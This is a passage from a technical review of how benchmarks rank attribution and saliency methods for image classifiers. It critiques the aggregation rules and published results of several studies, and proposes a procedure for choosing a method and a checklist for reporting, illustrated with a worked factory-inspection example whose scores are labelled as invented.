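| Method | Insertion | Deletion | PIC | AIC | Infidelity | Sensitivity | Mean rank | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.83 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4.50 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 4.83 | 3 |
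| Integrated gradients + SmoothGrad | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 5.00 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 5.33 | 4.5 |

Five reasonable-looking ways of combining the results for all 11 methods produce four different winners:

| Rule | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Add the raw scores, subtracting those where lower is better | Occlusion (1.333) | Grad-CAM (1.257) |
| Average the six ranks | Guided backpropagation (3.83) | Grad-CAM (4.50) |
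| Take the median of the six ranks | Grad-CAM (2) | SmoothGrad (3) |
| Leave out guided backpropagation, rank again and average | Grad-CAM (4.00) | Integrated gradients + SmoothGrad (4.33) |
| Do the same, but count PIC and AIC as one metric | Integrated gradients + SmoothGrad (4.40) | Three methods tied (4.60) |

Adding raw scores fails because the scales differ. Sensitivity runs from 0 to 0.773 here, but infidelity only from 0.075 to 0.090, so infidelity hardly affects the total. Occlusion ranks first because its sensitivity is zero, probably because of a software fault. With the sensitivity of 0.467 it scored on a vision transformer, it would rank sixth.

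Ranks remove the problem of scale but exaggerate small differences. Nine of the 11 infidelity scores lie between 0.080 and 0.087, yet they fill every rank from 2 to 10. Gaps this small can appear even when two methods should give the same result, as happens with CLIP, the image-and-text model. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats ReLU, an operation that CLIP's image network doesn't use, so the two methods should give identical maps. Their insertion, deletion and PIC scores are identical, but their infidelity scores are 0.143 and 0.139, which puts them at least two places apart.

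PIC and AIC measure different things, but their published values on ImageNet are identical to three decimals for every method and network. The software probably recorded one metric under both names, so Grad-CAM, which scores best on that metric, is credited twice for the same result.

The mean rank also hides disagreement between the metrics. Grad-CAM's 4.50 comes from three first places, a third place and two places near the bottom. Guided backpropagation has the best mean rank because it never places below fifth, although its maps hardly depended on the trained weights in the 2018 randomisation tests. None of the six metrics tests for that dependence.

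### SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and occlusion on three networks

Kowsar and colleagues ran the same tests on a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP, and on ten medical datasets as well as ImageNet. The methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, occlusion, and integrated gradients with five of its variants. They didn't test LIME or any form of SHAP. The table gives the method with the best average rank for each kind of image:

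| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Grad-CAM (2.67) | Grad-CAM (2.17) | SmoothGrad (2.83) |
| CT | Plain gradient and Blur IG (4.83) | Grad-CAM (4.00) | Grad-CAM (4.22) |
| Eye | SmoothGrad (2.33) | Grad-CAM (2.67) | Integrated gradients (4.08) |
| Microscopy | Plain gradient and SmoothGrad (4.17) | Grad-CAM (3.06) | Occlusion (4.44) |
| Skin | Guided backpropagation (4.17) | Guided backpropagation (3.83) | Occlusion (2.83) |
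| Ultrasound | Plain gradient (3.83) | Integrated gradients + SmoothGrad (3.67) | Occlusion (4.00) |
| Overall | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Occlusion |

They conclude that the choice of method should depend on the network and the kind of image, and provide a selection guide. This conclusion is plausible, since the ranking of methods by localisation on one network is also a weak guide to their ranking on another. The specific recommendations are much less certain because the published results conflict.

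The supplementary results are a safer source for average ranks than the summary, because their averages agree with the scores printed beside them. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM's average rank is 2.67 in the summary but 4.50 in the supplementary results, behind guided backpropagation. For CLIP on ImageNet, SmoothGrad ranks first in the summary with 2.83 but averages 5.50 in the supplementary results. First place there goes to IG-IDGI, a variant of integrated gradients designed to remove noise, with 3.33.

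The overall ranks also contain errors. For ViT-Base, no method ranks second or third, two rank sixth, and one of the 11 methods ranks twelfth. The ranks for CLIP skip third and fourth and also go up to twelfth. The ranking may originally have included other methods.

For ResNet-50, the overall order of the methods matches the order from an average that weights each dataset equally. That average gives CT three times the weight of ImageNet, because CT has three datasets. If each kind of image is weighted equally instead, SmoothGrad still ranks first, but plain gradients fall from second to fourth.

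Kowsar and colleagues attribute occlusion's success on CLIP to CLIP's training, which matches images with text instead of separating classes. This might make its gradients less useful for explaining a class. They support this by saying that CLIP and ViT-Base have the same architecture. However, the supplementary material lists ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches and CLIP with 32-pixel patches, so ViT-Base divides each image into 196 patches and CLIP into 49. The training therefore isn't the only difference between the two models.

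Some individual scores are more useful than the overall ranks. On ViT-Base with ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.525, but Guided IG did much better on deletion, with 0.068 against Grad-CAM's 0.138. Someone looking for a small patch that restores the prediction would choose Grad-CAM, while someone who wants to remove the evidence quickly would choose Guided IG, although the deletion result depends on what fills the removed pixels. Averaging the two scores would be less helpful for either purpose.

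### LATEC: 17 methods and 20 metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a much larger benchmark designed to deal with these aggregation problems. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, 6 robustness (stability) and 3 complexity (how concise a map is). It leaves out localisation because that requires object outlines.

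The benchmark covers 2D images, 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe a 3D shape), with three datasets and three networks for each. For 2D images, the datasets are ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite pictures, and the networks are ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer called DeiT. Not every method works on every network or kind of data, which leaves 7,560 combinations with 50 scores each, or 378,000 scores in all.

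Klein and colleagues combine the scores as follows:

1. Standardise each metric's scores.
2. Take the median score for each combination of network and dataset, so that a few extreme images can't dominate.
3. Average these medians for each method and metric.
4. Rank the methods separately on each metric.
5. Report the mean, the median and the standard deviation of each method's ranks.

A mean rank should be reported with its standard deviation, which shows how much the ranks vary. On flat images, integrated gradients has a mean robustness rank of 8.3 out of 17, which looks average, but its six ranks are 1, 1, 13, 11, 12 and 12. Their standard deviation is 5.2, slightly more than the 4.9 or so expected from ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17.

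The study used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers, to check whether the metrics agreed more than chance. For each method, it tested whether the ranks varied significantly less across metrics than random ranks would, with a 10% chance of a false positive. The metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and Deep SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, input × gradient, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT. Agreement doesn't mean that a method is good, since the metrics mostly agreed that Kernel SHAP was poor.

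The next table gives LATEC's average ranks on 2D images. Each cell gives the rank among 14 methods on convolutional networks, followed by the rank among 17 on the transformer.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1.5 | 13.5 / 15.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 / 6.5 | 8 / 5 | 5 / 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 / 9.5 | 2 / 12.5 | 12 / 10 |
| Kernel SHAP | 13 / 15 | 13 / 17 | 13.5 / 17 |
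| LIME | 14 / 16.5 | 14 / 15.5 | 6 / 9 |

Expected Gradients unexpectedly performed best in the LATEC benchmark, which treats it as the same method as Gradient SHAP. Klein and colleagues reviewed 18 earlier studies, none of which had tested it. They recommend it as a first choice, particularly when no single baseline is an obvious fit.

Gradient SHAP's lead in robustness is partly due to counting similar metrics separately. On flat images, it came first on three closely related measures, which divide the change in the map by the change in the input, the output or the network's internal features. It came ninth, seventh and sixth on the other three. If the related measures are counted as one, its mean rank worsens from 4.2 to 5.75, which is still the best, but its lead over the next method shrinks from 1.3 to about 0.6. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found Gradient SHAP slightly less stable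 than integrated gradients, so the recommendation needs checking on other networks.

LATEC's results for LIME and Kernel SHAP shouldn't count against either method. LATEC ran both with 10 trials per image and a grid of 16-pixel squares, which makes 196 regions at the usual image size. Ten trials can't determine 196 coefficients, one for each region, so the maps are largely sampling noise. Klein and colleagues advise against using the two methods on images, but a comparison with 1,000 trials could give quite different results.

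### What LATEC's metrics miss

Klein and colleagues warn that their own complexity metrics treat pixels separately and ignore their positions. One metric measures how unequal the pixel values are, one counts the pixels above a threshold, and one calculates the entropy of the map, which rises as the values spread over more pixels. Suppose one map marks a 32-by-32 block, or 1,024 pixels, and another marks 100 single pixels scattered over the image. If all marked pixels have equal values, the entropies are $\ln 1024 = 6.9$ and $\ln 100 = 4.6$, so the scattered pixels count as the simpler explanation. This is why Grad-CAM scores badly on these metrics, although most people would find one block easier to read.

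Their analysis also shows how a metric can favour a method that works the same way. Occlusion, which hides large windows, did well on a test that removes large patches and worse on tests that remove small groups of pixels. Insertion, deletion and a third test called pixel flipping tended to rank methods alike, so including all three counts one idea three times. ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels more smoothly, was negatively correlated with them.

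One of LATEC's 11 faithfulness metrics, "sufficiency", hardly works on ImageNet. It checks whether images with similar maps have the same predicted class, unlike the removal measure called sufficiency in earlier sections. A sample of 50 images from 1,000 classes rarely contains enough images of the same class for this check, but the metric still counts as much as the others.

The results of LATEC and of Kowsar and colleagues seem to conflict on whether rankings transfer. LATEC found only small differences in ranking between networks and between datasets of the same kind, except for Grad-CAM, its relatives and a method called LRP. Averaging over many metrics and networks may hide differences that a smaller study would show. The results also conflict on SmoothGrad. LATEC found that adding it did not substantially improve faithfulness, but in Kowsar and colleagues' benchmark it raised the plain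 gradient's insertion score on ResNet-50 from 0.187 to 0.564.

### Whether better metrics would agree

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which these disagreements could disappear. It writes ten faithfulness metrics in a common form and proves that one map can be optimal on all of them. The proof assumes that some map exists in which, of any two sets of regions, the one with the higher total score has the larger effect when removed.

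No such map exists for the four-region example. Removing C alone lowers the score by 0.1, while removing A or B alone has no effect, so C needs a higher value than either. But removing A and B together lowers the score by 0.8, while removing A and C together lowers it by only 0.1, so A and B need a higher total than A and C. That requires B to have a higher value than C, which contradicts the first requirement. When evidence is redundant, metrics can disagree even if nobody has made a mistake.

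Guo and colleagues also train a network to produce maps, filtering its training examples with the same ten metrics and optimising a closely related measure. They report that the network had the best overall faithfulness on those metrics across 12 tasks. As with LiMA's insertion scores, this result mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, including completeness and a form of faithfulness. Some disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

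Two methods may also disagree only because their baselines differ. In simulations by Koenen and Wright, a feature with a large effect against a baseline of zeros could have little or no effect against a baseline of averages.

Sarpong and Commey suggest ruling out such causes before reporting a disagreement. The researcher should check that the two methods explain the same output and use the same features, and compare their baselines and how they represent missing features. The researcher should also rerun each method with more computation to measure its approximation error. If the explanations still differ when all of this matches, the disagreement is genuine.

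### A procedure for choosing

The safest way to avoid picking a convenient rule is to make most of the decisions before seeing any scores.

1. **State the use.** Write down who will read the map and what they will decide with it. "Explain the model" is too vague to favour any criterion.
2. **Set weights and minimum scores.** Give each criterion a weight, and combine related metrics within a criterion so that they count once. Set a minimum for anything essential, so that a good score elsewhere can't make up for failing it.
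3. **Drop methods that fail the controls.** Remove methods whose maps barely change when the weights are random, or that do no better than an edge filter or a central blob on the tests that matter. Do this before ranking, because ranks depend on which other methods are present.
4. **Report each criterion separately.** Give the scores in their original units, with a 95% interval for the difference between methods. A weighted total can go beside them but shouldn't replace them.
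5. **Change the rule.** Recalculate the result with somewhat different weights and with medians instead of means. If the winner changes, report a trade-off or a tie.
6. **Repeat on the model that people will use.** A published ranking is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but the final test needs the deployed network and the images it will receive.

Scores need a common scale before they can be weighted and added. One option is to set 0 at the score of the best control and 1 at a target fixed in advance. If the best control has a deletion area of 0.70 and the target is 0.50, an area of 0.55 becomes $(0.70-0.55)/(0.70-0.50) = 0.75$. Unlike a rank, this number doesn't change when another method is added to the comparison.

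### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using attributions should report. For an image classifier, they amount to the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Architecture, training data, target class, and whether the map explains a logit or a probability |
| Features and display | Pixels or regions, how the regions were drawn, and any absolute values, clipping, smoothing or rescaling |
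| Baseline | The colour, blur or set of images that stands for missing information |
| Meaning of absence | How hidden regions are filled, and how often each region is hidden |
| Path or sampling | Shape of the path and number of steps, or number and weighting of trials |
| Guarantees | Which properties, such as completeness, hold with these settings |
| Approximation | Random seeds, variation between runs, and error compared with a larger budget |
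| Sanity checks | Result of randomising the weights or the labels |
| Evidence | At least one faithfulness score and one stability score |
| Known failures | For example saturation, unnatural images or evidence the colour of the baseline |

Their sample report for integrated gradients on ResNet-50 is only a few lines long. It lists the predicted class's logit, a baseline with a 30-pixel blur, and 200 steps, with an error below 1% relative to 2,000 steps. It also gives an insertion area of 0.74 and a Max-Sensitivity of 0.18 at a radius of 0.02.

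The sample still lacks details needed to compare its scores with those of another study. It doesn't give the fill used for insertion, the area for random orders or the number of draws for Max-Sensitivity, and each of these can change the conclusion. A comparison of methods should therefore also report the settings of each metric, the control scores, the number of images and blank maps left out, the software versions, and the rule that combined the scores.

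### A worked choice: scratches on metal parts

Suppose a factory uses a ResNet-50 to sort photographs of metal parts into "scratched" and "sound". An inspector rechecks every rejected part and wants to know where to look. An engineer wants to know whether the classifier relies on the scratches or on something else, such as the reflection from a clamp.

With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the maps should explain that difference. A published deletion area for ImageNet isn't a useful benchmark here. As Klein and colleagues point out, when a two-class network can no longer recognise anything, its probability tends towards 0.5 rather than 0, which makes the area larger.

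The factory tests five methods. Guided backpropagation draws the scratches sharply, but its maps look almost the same after the weights are randomised, so it drops out. The other four get these invented scores, on the scale from 0 (best control) to 1 (target):

| Method | Decisiveness | Comprehensiveness | Response to anomalies | Semantic alignment | Inspector's total | Engineer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
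| Grad-CAM | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The inspector's weights, in column order, are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The engineer's are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0, because a map that correctly marks the clamp shouldn't lose points for missing the scratch. Both also require a score of at least 0.5 for the response to anomalies, which all four methods reach.

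If the test set has 60 scratched parts, and the difference between two methods' totals has a standard deviation of 0.3 across parts, the margin of error is about 0.08. Grad-CAM's lead of 0.09 for the inspector just exceeds that margin. Kernel SHAP's lead of 0.03 over integrated gradients for the engineer doesn't, and confirming it would take nearly 400 scratched parts. The engineer can reasonably choose integrated gradients because 50 steps take less computing time than 1,000 trials, or run both methods and examine the parts where they differ.

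If the factory later replaces the ResNet-50, it should repeat the checks, particularly for Grad-CAM. It can also use the test from the mammography audit, filling in the scratch and then the clamp's reflection to see which of them changes the classifier's prediction and should therefore appear on the map.
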